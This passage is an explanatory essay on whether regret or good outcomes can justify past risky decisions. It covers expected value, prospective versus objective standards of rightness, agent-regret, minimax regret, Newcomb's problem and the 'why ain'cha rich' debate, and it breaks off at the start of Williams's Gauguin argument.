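# Whether regret or good outcomes can justify past risky decisions

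## Sound decisions and fortunate outcomes

People often have to choose before they know the facts that will determine the result. A surgeon operates without knowing how the patient will respond, and a company launches a product without knowing whether it has a hidden fault. A careful choice can therefore end badly, and a reckless one can end well. Someone looking back may regret the choice, be glad of it, or point out that it worked. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and decision analysts (who advise on choices by weighing possible results against their probabilities) disagree about how much the outcome or these later reactions show about whether the choice was justified at the time.

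The complaint that people confuse bad luck with bad judgement goes back at least to 1662, when the French philosopher Antoine Arnauld made it. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes him alongside the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote in 1984 that a decision is a bet, so its evaluation "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Edwards thought the point elementary and very familiar, and among decision analysts it is. But judging decisions by their outcomes is common enough that poker players have a name for it, "resulting", and psychologists study a form of it as outcome bias. Even statisticians do it, according to *Winning Isn’t the Only Thing* (Amstat News, 2026).

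### Stakes, odds and expected value

The usual way to combine stakes and odds is to compute an expected value by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. A ticket that pays 100 with probability one half, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 50. No single ticket pays 50, but that is the average payout over many such tickets. People use expected values to compare options before they know the result.

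Suppose that a firm has a new product which may contain a serious flaw. It can release the product now, or test it first. Testing costs a little money and time, but it finds the flaw if there is one and the firm then repairs it. The payoffs, in any unit one likes, are these:

| | Product is safe | Product is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | −200 |
| Test first | 8 | 8 |

If the evidence supports a 10% probability of a flaw, releasing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−200) = −11, while testing is worth 8. Testing is better by 19 in expectation, but releasing now gives the better result nine times in ten, because the firm earns 10 instead of 8 when the product is safe.

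If a hundred firms in this position all release without testing, about ninety gain 10 each, for a total of 900, and the other ten lose 200 each, for a total of 2,000. Together they lose 1,100, whereas a hundred firms that tested would gain 800. Ninety managers can truthfully report that skipping the test left their firms better off, even though all hundred made the same bad bet.

The verdict depends on the 10% figure. If *p* is the probability of a flaw, releasing is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 200*p*, or 10 − 210*p*. That exceeds 8 only when *p* is below 2/210, or about 0.95%. Releasing is worth 8.95 if the probability is 0.5%, but only 5.8 if it is 2%. So it does not help the firm much to say that it considered a flaw unlikely. A 5% chance is unlikely in the ordinary sense, yet it makes the expected value of releasing slightly negative. Whether the decision was sound depends almost entirely on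 whether the evidence put the risk above or below 0.95%, and that can be hard to establish. It would take records on several hundred comparable products to tell 0.5% from 2% with much confidence.

### Three standards for judging a choice

So far the probabilities have been those that the evidence supported. One could judge the firm by other facts instead, and moral philosophers have long argued over which facts count. The main candidates are:

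- The objective standard, which judges a decision by which option would in fact have turned out best.
- The prospective standard, which judges it by the options, stakes and probabilities that the evidence available at the time supported.
- The subjective standard, which judges it by what the agent actually believed, well founded or not.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, the philosopher Zimmerman describes a case in which the objective, subjective and prospective standards for what someone ought to do all give different answers. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for a patient's skin complaint. Drug A would in fact be best for him, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her points to C. If she asks a well-informed friend what she ought to do, it doesn't help her to hear that she ought objectively to give A, subjectively B and prospectively C, because she can give only one drug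 and wants to know which. Zimmerman infers that only one of the standards can determine what a conscientious person is asking about, and he thinks it is the prospective one.

The standards similarly give different verdicts in the firm's case. Suppose its managers have talked themselves into believing that the product cannot be flawed, the evidence in their files supports a 10% chance of a flaw, and the product is in fact safe. Releasing it meets the objective standard by luck and the subjective standard through wishful thinking, but fails the prospective standard. If the product were flawed, only the objective verdict would change.

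The subjective standard looks too easy to meet, since a firm could pass it by never opening its own test reports. Mason (2013), in *Objectivism and Prospectivism About Rightness*, relays Zimmerman's complaints that people could discover their obligations just by introspection and that badly misguided people would act rightly so long as they were sincere. Mason's own version of the prospective standard asks what a reasonable agent in that position would have believed. This is more demanding than asking what the agent did believe, but less demanding than requiring perfect rationality, which no real person could achieve. Under this version, an unread report on a manager's desk would count against the firm. A sound decision is one that passes the prospective standard, whatever its outcome.

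Zimmerman's first, rough formulation of the prospective view is that one ought to choose whatever is *probably* the best option. For the firm, that would favour release, which has a 90% chance of being the better of the two options. *The “Prospective View” of Obligation* (Smith, 2011) reports that he goes on to defend a formulation based on expected value instead, so that the size of a possible loss counts as well as its probability.

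Maximising expected value may not always be the right rule. In his later work, Zimmerman asks for the agent's "best bet", which is often but perhaps not always the option with the highest expected value, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Ignorance and Moral Obligation*. Mason allows that guarding against the worst case may be more appropriate where the risks fall disproportionately on one person or group. For the firm at 10%, both rules favour testing, which has the higher expected value and the better worst case (8 against −200). At 0.5%, expected value favours release, while the worst-case rule still favours testing. If customers would bear most of the loss of 200, it is debatable which rule the firm should have used.

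### Jackson's drug case

The best-known argument for the prospective standard over the objective one comes from another case about Jill, which Frank Jackson published in 1991. It resembles an earlier case by Donald Regan. Jill's patient again has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. One drug is very likely to relieve it without curing it completely. Of two other drugs, one would cure him completely and the other would kill him, and Jill has no way to tell which is which.

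Nearly everyone agrees that Jill should prescribe the drug that offers only a partial cure. Zimmerman's values, which Smith reproduces, show why: 50 for a complete cure, 40 for a partial cure, 0 for no treatment and −100 for death. The safe drug is then worth 40, while each of the other two, being equally likely to cure or kill, is worth 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × (−100) = −25. On these values, Jill would have to be more than 93% sure which drug was the complete cure before gambling on it made sense.

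Jill's case is a stronger objection to the objective standard than the firm's. When the firm tests, it might be choosing what is objectively best, since the product might be flawed. Jill knows that the safe drug is not objectively best, because one of the two risky drugs would certainly do better, yet she still seems plainly right to choose it. An objectivist cannot avoid the problem by advising her to maximise her chance of doing what is objectively best, because that chance is 50% with either risky drug and zero with the safe one.

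Zimmerman uses this to argue against the objective standard. A conscientious person does not deliberately do what she believes to be wrong. Yet a conscientious doctor in Jill's position would give the safe drug, knowing that this is wrong by the objective standard. So that standard must be incorrect.

Smith accepts that Jill should give the safe drug but thinks that the argument proves too much. She imagines another doctor, Harry, whose patient has a tremor. He can do nothing or choose one of two treatments. He cannot estimate any of the probabilities, but he knows the worst possible outcome of each option, which Smith values at −30 for doing nothing and at −110 and −160 for the treatments. A reliable senior colleague then tells him that doing nothing does *not* have the highest expected value. It still seems sensible for Harry to do nothing, since he does not know which treatment is better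 and either might leave the patient without the use of a hand. But he would then be knowingly doing what is wrong by the prospective standard. By Zimmerman's reasoning, we must therefore reject that standard too, in favour of minimising the worst possible loss, and presumably a similar case would force us to reject that rule as well. Smith concludes that the reasoning is defective, which seems right. Her example is also relevant to the firm, because managers who cannot even roughly estimate the chance of a flaw are closer to Harry's position than to Jill's.

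Mason defends the prospective standard with a different argument, which looks stronger. She compares Jill with a tennis player who has three strategies. One will win many points but lose the match, and of the other two, one will win the match and the other will lose it badly. If only winning matters, the player should gamble. A patient's health is different, because a partial cure is worth nearly as much as a complete one and far more than death. If it matters *how much* good an action does, and not only whether it does the most good possible, it would be irrational to ignore the risk of disaster for a chance at the best outcome. The right choice therefore depends on what one values. Someone who counted everything short of the best outcome as worthless would have no reason to prefer the safe drug, though it is hard to think of anyone who feels that way about patients or customers.

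### The objectivist's reply

Fred Feldman, as Mason notes, simply insists that in a case like Jill's the doctor ought to prescribe the drug that would actually be best. Graham, in *Subjective versus Objective Moral Wrongness*, defends this view more carefully by separating what is wrong from what is blameworthy.

In his central example, Chen can flip a light switch to help Gomez look for her wallet. All her evidence indicates that the light will come on and nothing else will happen, but somebody has wired the switch to a bomb that will kill twenty people. For the objectivist, flipping the switch is wrong, but Chen is not at all to blame if she does it, just as a person is not to blame for taking someone else's identical jacket from a cloakroom by mistake. The objectivist would even blame her for not flipping it, since as far as she can tell, she would be refusing to help when helping would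 not harm or burden anyone.

Graham rejects the charge that an objective theory cannot guide anyone who is unsure of the facts, replying that it can supply the values and leave the uncertainty to decision theory. For example, someone who cares only about their own well-being, and decides that it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, can score each possible result by that measure and then choose by whatever decision rule is reasonable. A doctor can do the same with an objective theory of morality. Graham also wrote in an earlier article that a conscientious person will sometimes do what she knows to be a minor wrong to avoid risking a much graver one. Jill's choice of the safe drug would be an example.

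Mason responds that little disagreement then remains. If wrongs come in amounts that one can weigh against probabilities, "less wrong" seems to mean "less bad", and Graham recommends the same act as she does while calling it wrong. If they do not, nobody can work out when the risk of a graver wrong is worth running. She would keep the objective notion but call it "bestness", and she thinks it is useful mainly for learning. For example, a doctor who later discovers that blood type determines which drug cures has good reason to say that the other drug would have been right, and to check blood types from then on.

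The objective standard also requires a fact about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. We can easily stipulate one for Jill, but such facts are often hard to find in real life. Hajek goes further in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* and calls the foundations of objective consequentialism highly dubious. Objective consequentialism is roughly the theory that the right act is the one with the best actual consequences.

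Graham's defence does little to justify a risky decision that happened to turn out well, which is its most important implication for judging past decisions. If Chen would deserve blame for refusing to flip the switch, even though refusing would have saved twenty lives, then a firm that skips its test at a 10% risk can deserve blame even though its product was safe. The good result shows only that releasing the product turned out to be the better option, not that the managers had adequate reason to release it, which is what people usually dispute when they ask whether a past risk was justified.

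### Three claims about outcomes

"It worked, so it was the right call" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

Saying that a good outcome justified a risky decision can mean that the outcome made the decision right. This is more or less true on the objective standard, provided that the alternative would have gone worse, but it is false on the prospective standard, because later events can't change what the evidence supported at the time. Zimmerman, discussing an argument of W. D. Ross's, has Jill throw a cloth over the drugs and pick one at random. If she picks the best one, the patient is lucky, but Jill's conduct is no less unreasonable.

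It can also mean that the outcome is *evidence* that the decision was right. Someone who holds the prospective standard can accept this, since observers seldom know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey point out that a judge who does not know the decision-maker's probabilities may reasonably treat whatever happened as more likely than it would otherwise have seemed. If the judge knows only that a space shuttle had an accident, it is fair to begin by suspecting bad decisions. But the outcome is evidence about the decision only when the judge lacks information the decision-maker had. Drawing cards with replacement can help someone estimate how many in an unfamiliar deck are red, but it teaches them nothing about a deck they already know is ordinary. Likewise, if an auditor has already established that the firm's evidence supported a 10% risk, learning that the product was safe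 adds nothing to the case for having released it.

Finally, it can mean that the outcome changes what people *owe* one another afterwards. Suppose the evidence had supported a risk of 0.5%, so that releasing the product was the sound choice by expected value, and the product then proved to be flawed. The firm may well owe its customers repairs and compensation even though nobody there chose badly. Baron and Hershey think it generally makes sense to punish people more severely for more severe consequences. One reason is that it is usually difficult to find out what people knew, so the severity of the harm is a clue to how negligent they were. Another is that such a rule might set clearer precedents for others. The second reason could justify a penalty even where everyone agrees about what the decision-maker knew, so a penalty alone does not show that the decision was unsound.

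## Regret and what it shows about a choice

A person who says "I regret it" may be sorry about how things went, think they chose badly, or feel obliged to make amends to whoever got hurt. Only the thought that they chose badly is a judgement about the choice.

The firm in the earlier example faces a 10% risk that its product has a serious flaw. If the managers test the product and find nothing wrong, they may well wish they had saved the money. This is outcome regret, since they wish things had turned out otherwise without thinking that they chose badly. If they instead skip the test because nobody opened the file containing the 10% estimate, they have grounds for self-reproach even if the product turns out to be safe. Self-reproach is the judgement that one chose badly given what one knew or should have known.

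Outcome regret requires very little. As Sussman points out in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, someone can regret that the summer was hot, that human life is short, or even that nobody can square the circle. People can also regret part of something while being glad of the whole, as parents do when they are sorry that their children cannot both grow up and stay small. Self-reproach, which Sussman calls remorse, requires believing that one was at fault. People who feel it are usually ready to apologise, compensate or accept punishment, though they can also feel it about something merely foolish, such as an unwise purchase.

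In decision theory, payoff regret is the best payoff available in the state that came about minus the payoff received, whether or not anyone feels regret. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people also have a further feeling, agent-regret, about what they themselves did, even when they were not at fault.

### The lorry driver

Williams's example is a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. Sussman adds that the driver was sober and attentive, was driving at a safe speed, and kept his vehicle in good repair. Everyone who hears about the accident may be sorry that it happened, but Williams thought the driver would feel something more, close to self-reproach. He would want to make amends himself, and a payment from a common insurance fund would not satisfy him.

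Williams predicted how drivers would react, but he also thought that the feeling need not be confused in any way, and that only "an insane concept of rationality" would rule it out. He reasoned that people cannot detach themselves from the unintended aspects of their actions and still keep their identity and character as agents.

The difficulty is that the driver and the bystanders can agree about every fact. If the bystanders would be wrong to blame him, it is hard to see why he should do anything like blaming himself. So it is tempting to look for explanations on which agent-regret is decent, or useful, but not strictly correct. Sussman goes through several:

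- Driving imposes risks on other people, and drivers enjoy the benefits when all goes well, so it may be fair that they bear most of the cost when it goes badly. But insurance would take care of that, and it would not explain why the driver should want to make amends himself.
- People judge their own conduct leniently, so a decent driver will suspect that he was at fault even if he cannot say how. The stakes are also lopsided. It is unjust to withhold an apology that one owes, whereas it is usually a kindness to offer one that nobody is owed. A driver who is 95% sure of his innocence could therefore still have good reason to act contrite.
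- The parents will probably blame the driver at first, and it would be cruel of him to argue his case with them while they grieve.

On these accounts, we should worry about a driver who felt nothing, because he would probably be complacent or arrogant, but the driver's regret is not accurate about anything.

Susan Wolf gives a kinder account of agent-regret, one without self-blame. She thinks it expresses an unnamed virtue: accepting that one's actions affect others in ways one neither intended nor foresaw. Sussman replies that such a virtue should also cover omissions and happy accidents. He imagines a cyclist who cannot stop in time and knocks a child out of the path of a truck, badly injuring himself. The cyclist may be glad he did it, but the parents do not seem to owe him the gratitude they would owe a deliberate rescuer. Besides, without self-blame, the driver is left wishing he had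 not been the one at the wheel. His wife could wish the same, and the wish gives neither of them a reason to make amends.

Sussman himself thinks agent-regret is rational, for a different reason. As the lorry approached, someone would have been entitled to ram it if that was the only way to save the child, even though the driver was innocent. The driver would also have been entitled to defend himself. Bad luck had made the two sides enemies, though nobody had done wrong. Afterwards they need a shared way to acknowledge that they are no longer enemies. No ritual exists for this, so they borrow the one for wrongdoing. The driver asks for forgiveness, expecting the parents to reply that there is nothing to forgive. If they never do, he may in time stop blaming himself.

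This explains why people feel no matching "agent-pride" about lucky good deeds, since an accidental benefit does not set anyone against anyone else. But the account has trouble with a driver who brakes a metre short of the child. His lorry was just as much of a threat until it stopped, so on this account he should need the same reconciliation. Most people would expect him to be badly shaken, but would be puzzled if he asked the parents for forgiveness. The death seems to matter in itself, as Williams thought.

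Nobody in this dispute thinks that the driver drove badly. Even the apology that Sussman recommends need not include a resolution to drive differently, because a faultless driver has nothing to change. In *Agent-Regret, Finitude, and the Irrevocability of the Past*, Bacharach (2024) describes what he calls a standard conception of regret, on which people mainly regret actions that came from poor deliberation, and regret helps them avoid similar decisions. He thinks that Williams found a way of evaluating one's past that does not depend on what one could and should have considered at the time. On this view, regret can be a painful awareness that one has led this particular life and that the chance of a different one has gone. If he is right, a person can have good reason for such regret even if their reasoning was sound.

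### From regret to a verdict

Someone who regrets a choice might argue that they chose badly, since people regret the choices they made badly. Whether this argument works depends on which kind of regret they have.

Outcome regret does not show that a decision was unsound. A person who pays 10 for a ticket with a one-half chance of paying 100, and then loses, will wish the ticket had won, but buying it was still a good bet. Agent-regret does not show that a decision was unsound either, because the lorry driver feels it despite having driven well. Payoff regret shows that the choice failed the objective standard, but a sound decision can also fail that standard.

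Treating self-reproach as proof that a choice was bad is circular, because to reproach oneself is already to judge that one chose badly. Whether that judgement is correct depends on what evidence the person had or should have sought. Self-reproach may help to establish this, because people often know things about their own decisions that nobody else does. If a manager says "I saw the report and put it in a drawer", her colleagues learn something important, but they would learn just as much if she said it without remorse. If a driver feels guilty but cannot name anything he did wrong, his guilt is a reason to check the brakes and the speed records, but it adds little if those turn out to be fine.

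The argument "I have no regrets, so I chose well" fails in similar ways. The ninety or so managers who skipped the test and whose products turned out not to be flawed can sincerely say that they have no regrets. Their payoff regret is zero because no other choice would have paid more, but they took the same risk as the managers whose products were flawed. A lack of agent-regret is no better as evidence of a good choice, since there may have been no victim, or the speaker may not care about victims.

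If someone who says they have no regrets means that they don't blame themselves, it matters how carefully they looked for mistakes. A manager who never opened the file will have a clear conscience, but only because of the same omission that made her decision unsound. If she has reviewed what she knew and found no mistake, her clear conscience is stronger evidence that she decided well, though how strong depends on how thorough the review was.

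Some people say "no regrets" to mean that they are glad of the life that followed, or that success justified the gamble, as Williams thought it might for a painter like Gauguin. Both claims need their own arguments, because someone can have no regret of any kind without being especially glad of anything.

### Regret as a number

Payoff regret is easy to calculate for the firm. If the product is safe, the best available payoff is 10, from releasing it. If it is flawed, the best is 8, from testing it. Subtracting what the firm actually receives gives:

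| Payoff regret | Product is safe | Product is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 − 10 = 0 | 8 − (−200) = 208 |
| Test first | 10 − 8 = 2 | 8 − 8 = 0 |

At a 10% risk, testing is the sound choice, yet nine times in ten it leaves the firm with a payoff regret of 2, whereas releasing would have left none. Judging the options by how often they lead to regret would therefore favour the wrong one. This is common when a precaution slightly reduces the payoff and usually turns out to have been unnecessary. It does not always happen, since at a 0.5% risk releasing would be the sound choice and would nearly always leave no payoff regret. In Jackson's drug case, however, the doctor who rightly gives the safe drug is *certain* to have a payoff regret of 10, because a complete cure was available.

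Testing leads to regret more often than releasing does, but its expected payoff regret is smaller. The expected payoff regret is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 for testing and 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 208 = 20.8 for releasing. The difference of 19 equals the difference between their expected values (8 for testing and −11 for releasing).

This is no coincidence. Write *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff of option *a* in state *s*, *m*(*s*) for the best payoff available in that state, and *p*(*s*) for the state's probability. The payoff regret of *a* in *s* is *m*(*s*) − *u*(*a*, *s*), so

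expected payoff regret of *a* = Σ *p*(*s*)*m*(*s*) − Σ *p*(*s*)*u*(*a*, *s*).

The second sum is the expected payoff of *a*. The first does not contain *a*, so it is the same for every option. Here it is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8, so the expected payoff regrets of the two options are 9.8 − (−11) = 20.8 and 9.8 − 8 = 1.8. The option with the highest expected payoff therefore always has the lowest expected payoff regret. Someone who wants to minimise regret in this sense does not need a new theory of choice, provided the probabilities of the states do not depend on what they choose.

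The firm would average 9.8 if it always knew before choosing whether the product was flawed. It averages 8 by testing, so it should pay up to 1.8 for that information. The regret that remains after the sound choice therefore measures the cost of the firm's ignorance rather than bad judgement.

### Minimax regret and regret theory

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the minimax-regret rule in 1951, which uses payoff regrets without any probabilities. The rule selects the option whose largest possible payoff regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 208 for releasing and 2 for testing, so the rule favours testing.

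Minimax regret is a little less pessimistic than the rule of guarding against the worst case. Suppose testing was so expensive that it left the firm with −150 whether or not the product was flawed. The worst-case rule would still favour testing, because −150 is better than the −200 from releasing a flawed product. But the firm could regret testing by as much as 160 and releasing by at most 50, so minimax regret would favour release.

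With the original payoffs, however, minimax regret favours testing whatever the evidence is. If the probability of a flaw is 0.1%, releasing is worth 10 − 210 × 0.001 = 9.79 and testing is worth 8. But the maximum regret is still 208 for releasing and 2 for testing, so the rule favours testing, as it would if the probability were one in a billion. This may be tolerable for someone who has no idea of the probabilities, like Smith's doctor Harry, but a firm whose records support a figure of 0.1% would be ignoring good evidence if it used this rule.

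The rule's recommendation can also depend, oddly, on options that nobody should take. Suppose the firm could launch the product in every country at once, earning 300 if it is safe and losing 10,000 if it is flawed. If the product is safe, the best available payoff is now 300, so the payoff regret is 290 for the ordinary release and 292 for testing. If it is flawed, the regrets are still 208 for the ordinary release and 0 for testing, and the regret for the worldwide launch is 10,008. The ordinary release now has the smallest maximum regret, so adding the worldwide launch has switched the rule's recommendation from testing to releasing. At a 10% risk of a flaw, the worldwide launch has an expected value of −730, and adding it doesn't change the expected values of the other two options.

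In 1982, David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, published a different approach called regret theory. They treated regret as something people anticipate and try to avoid. In their theory, how much someone enjoys a result depends partly on what they would have got from the option they turned down, and falling short of that by twice as much can hurt more than twice as much.

This could change a decision if, for example, the risk of a flaw is 0.5%. Releasing then has a 99.5% chance of turning out better than testing by 2, an expected gain of 1.99, and a 0.5% chance of turning out worse by 208, an expected loss of 1.04. On expected value, the firm should release. But if the managers would feel the loss of 208 as though it were three times as large, the expected loss rises to 3.12, and they will test.

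It is debatable whether that makes testing the sound choice. The distress managers anticipate would be bad for them, so it has some claim to count. But they are deciding for customers and shareholders too, and their own future feelings seem a poor reason to delay something useful. Anticipated regret may also be one-sided. Managers who shelve a product for good may never find out that it was safe, so they have little reason to fear regretting too much caution. Regret theory allows a predicted feeling to count before the choice, but it gives no reason to think that a feeling which arrives afterwards changes whether the choice was sound.

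### Newcomb's problem

Most regret comes from learning something new. Regret might count more against a choice if the person could see it coming. In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2007) proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee that she will regret her decisions. He calls this Piaf's maxim, after Edith Piaf's song "Non, je ne regrette rien".

He supports a version of it by imagining a friend who has the same values as you and started with the same beliefs, but has since learned more. The friend can advise you what to do but cannot tell you what he learned. Surely you should take the advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as this friend, so if you already know which option she will favour, you should favour it now.

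Ordinary good bets pass this test. The firm that tests will probably wish it had released without testing, but it might instead be very relieved that it didn't, and on average its later preferences still favour testing. Jackson's doctor knows she will wish she had given a different drug, but she doesn't know which one.

Newcomb's problem is harder. Robert Nozick published it in 1969, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) gives a compact statement. An agent will receive the contents of one box no matter what, and can also take a second box that holds a small sum. A highly accurate predictor has already put a large sum in the first box if, and only if, it predicted that the agent would leave the second one alone. The agent knows all this but does not know what the prediction was. With the usual amounts of $1,000,000 and $1,000, and a predictor that is right 99% of the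 time about both kinds of people, the results are:

| | Take one box | Take both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| The million is there | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| The million is not there | $0 | $1,000 |
| Average return | $990,000 | $11,000 |

One-boxers find the million 99% of the time, which gives 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000. Two-boxers find it 1% of the time, which gives 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000. (If one starts instead from how often the predictor fills the box, Bayes' rule gives the same 99%, provided that it fills the box half the time, as *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) works out.)

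Under evidential decision theory, one should choose the option with the highest expected payoff, using the probabilities of the results *given* that one chooses it. This favours taking one box. Causal decision theory counts only what the choice can bring about. The money is already in the box or not, and taking both boxes always adds $1,000, so causal decision theory favours taking both.

The one-boxer can foresee her regret, because she knows that whatever she finds in the box, she will be $1,000 poorer than if she had taken both. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow describes a one-boxer, Erica, who admits this and stands by her choice. Arntzenius makes the point with smaller sums. The sure prize is $1, the possible prize is $10, and the predictor is 90% reliable, so the evidential expected value is $9 for taking one box and $2 for taking both. Suppose the agent sees what the boxes contain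 after her choice is recorded but before it is carried out, and she is unsure what she chose. Whatever she sees, she will hope that she asked for both. He concludes that evidential decision theory violates Piaf's maxim.

Minimising expected payoff regret also means taking both boxes, because one-boxing leaves a payoff regret of $1,000 in either state and two-boxing leaves none. Yet one-boxers average $979,000 more. The earlier proof does not apply if one uses the evidential probabilities, because they depend on the choice. The one-boxer always gets $1,000 less than the best payoff available to her, but that best payoff averages $991,000, compared with only $11,000 for the two-boxer.

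Causal decision theory can also lead to foreseeable regret, so the argument from regret does not clearly favor it. Arntzenius gives a case from Andy Egan in which Johnny can press a button that will kill all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing is worth 0. He thinks there is a 1% chance that he is a psychopath, so pressing is worth 0.01 × (−100) + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9, and a causal decision theorist would press. However, pressing would be strong evidence that he is a psychopath. Once he is sure that he will press, his estimate of that chance rises to 90%, pressing is worth −89, and he regrets his decision before he has carried it out. If he decides not to press, he becomes sure that he is not a psychopath and wishes he had decided to press.

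Arntzenius proposes that Johnny gradually adjust his opinion until he is roughly 10% confident that he will press and has no reason to adjust further. He concedes that it is odd for a theory to evaluate how confident Johnny should be in an action instead of the action itself. One could also conclude that Piaf's maxim is too strong. If Johnny will regret whatever he decides, his regret cannot be a reason for either choice.

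### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers reply that they end up richer than two-boxers. Weatherson (2024) sets out their argument in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, taking the steps nearly word for word from a paper by Arif Ahmed and Huw Price. The argument is that one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see that it does, so causal decision theorists are committed to an option that foreseeably does worse.

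This argument is more serious than a lucky manager's defense that "it worked", because luck averages out over many trials and both sides know the averages before anyone chooses. If a policy reliably makes people poorer, and money is all they want, it is natural to ask how it could be rational.

Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replies for the two-boxers that they never had a choice about the million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose. The riches were "reserved for the irrational". A predictor who is good at spotting irrational people and rewards them in advance will make irrational people rich. The one-boxer who leaves with a million chose between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller amount.

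Schwarz's blog post, also titled *Why ain'cha rich?*, supports the reply with an analogy. The host of a dinner for decision theorists offers a five-star menu to those who have defended the causal theory, and a choice between rotten rat meat and stale bread to those who have defended the evidential one. The causal theorists eat better, but this is no evidence about which theory is correct. Schwarz adds that everyone agrees that someone who could decide, *before* the prediction, what sort of chooser to be should become a one-boxer. That is a different choice from the one in Newcomb's problem, where the prediction has already been made.

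*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* calls this reply the "opportunity defence" and argues that not everyone can use it. In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of his own accord, but somebody would have forced him to do it if he had been about to do otherwise. Philosophers who use such cases typically claim that the person had no opportunity to do otherwise. The paper argues that anyone who accepts this claim must give up the defence.

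Lewis did not think his own reply should convince a one-boxer. He asked whether both sides could at least agree that a predictor might reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that it will reward whichever choice is irrational by the *evidential* theory. Once people believe the announcement, the evidential theory recommends the rewarded choice, so that choice is no longer irrational by that theory and the story is contradictory. An evidential decision theorist can therefore never knowingly be in the position Lewis thinks two-boxers are in. He regretfully called the dispute a standoff.

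Arntzenius proposed a counterexample in which the evidential theorist ends up poorer. Mary bets on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox, and knows that the Yankees win 90% of them. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, while a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor of both her choices and the games tells her whether she will win or lose the bet she is about to make.

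Under evidential decision theory, Mary should bet on the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because a winning bet on them pays $2 instead of the $1 she would win on the Yankees, and a losing bet loses $1 instead of $2. So she always bets on the Red Sox, and since they lose 90% of the time, she loses 70 cents a game on average. A causal decision theorist reasons that neither the bet nor the announcement affects who wins, always bets on the Yankees, and makes an average of 70 cents a game. This time the person who makes more money also has less regret, with an average payoff regret of $0.40 a game compared with Mary's $1.80.

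Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, make two objections. The first, which draws on Michael Dummett's work on when someone can coherently believe in backward causation, is that the example is subtly incoherent. The situation is certainly strange. Mary knows that she will win and is supposedly still free to back either team, so it seems that she can settle who wins the game by picking a ticket. Yet she is also supposed to think that the Yankees win nine games in ten regardless of which ticket she picks. Unusual causal assumptions matter for Newcomb's problem too. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that if leaving the $1,000 behind could really cause the predictor to have put the million in the box, causal decision theorists would also take one box.

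Their other objection is that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of bets. Ahmed's later book, as Schwarz reports it, explains why one might think so: what is foreseeable should depend on the evidence that the agent has when she chooses, and Mary has heard the announcement. Separating the bets by announcement gives a different picture:

| | Bet on the Yankees | Bet on the Red Sox |
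|---|---|---|
| Mary hears "you will win" | $1 | $2 |
| Mary hears "you will lose" | −$2 | −$1 |
| Average over all games | $0.70 | −$0.70 |

Whichever announcement Mary hears, bets on the Red Sox do $1 better. They do worse overall only because people who bet on the Red Sox hear "you will lose" much more often.

The objection has some force, but the Newcomb table has the same structure. Two-boxers get $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, and they do worse overall only because they find it much less often. So evidential theorists separate the cases when Mary has heard an announcement, but pool them when nobody has looked in the box. They can defend this, since Mary knows what she heard and the Newcomb agent doesn't know what the box contains. But causal theorists can equally insist on comparing people who face the same facts outside their control, which in Newcomb's problem include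 the contents of the box. Schwarz prefers that method, but admits that neither side can justify its choice of comparison without assuming what it wants to prove. Bales (2018), in *Richness and rationality*, likewise concludes that the argument from riches does not settle the dispute.

In another of Weatherson's cases, the evidential theorist does worse even though she hears no prophecy about her own bet. A player sees how a fair coin lands and announces "Up" or "Down". An opponent who can predict her strategy almost perfectly then tries to guess how the coin landed. Given the payoffs, everyone should say "Up" after heads. After tails, the evidential theorist says "Down", because people who plan to do that nearly always get 44, while people who plan to say "Up" get 34 on average. But her announcements reveal to her opponent how the coin landed, so she gets only 40 after heads and averages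 42 overall.

A player who follows one published version of causal decision theory always says "Up". Her opponent has to guess at random, and she averages 127. Most of that comes from the 400 she wins when the coin lands heads and the opponent guesses wrong.

If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the evidential theorist would be the richer of the two. But the theories disagree only about what to say after the coin lands tails, when nobody can win the prize. The size of the prize therefore has no bearing on the choice in dispute, even though it determines which player ends up richer.

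## Success as a justification: the Gauguin case

Someone who defends a gamble by pointing to its success may mean only that the success is evidence of good judgement. In "Moral Luck" (1976, revised 1981; The Information Philosopher reproduces the later text online), Williams argued that for a few choices, success is the only thing that could justify them. His argument is the strongest case for retrospective justification, which a decision gains only from what happens after it. Williams was arguing against the idea, which he found in Kant and in everyday thinking, that luck can affect how rich or happy people are but not whether they were ultimately justified in what they did.

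Williams's main example is a simplified version of the painter Paul Gauguin. Prospect's *Everyday philosophy* (2010) recounts that the real Gauguin left his wife and five children in 1885 and later moved to the South Seas. Williams's Gauguin also leaves his family, in grim circumstances, to live as a painter. He knows what they will suffer and accepts that they have a claim on him, but he goes anyway. Nobody can tell beforehand whether he will succeed, by which Williams means doing valuable work, whether or not the public notices. In such a situation, Williams claims, "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

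The argument has four steps:

1. When Gauguin leaves, nothing available to him settles whether he is justified, because that depends on whether he can become the painter he hopes to be.
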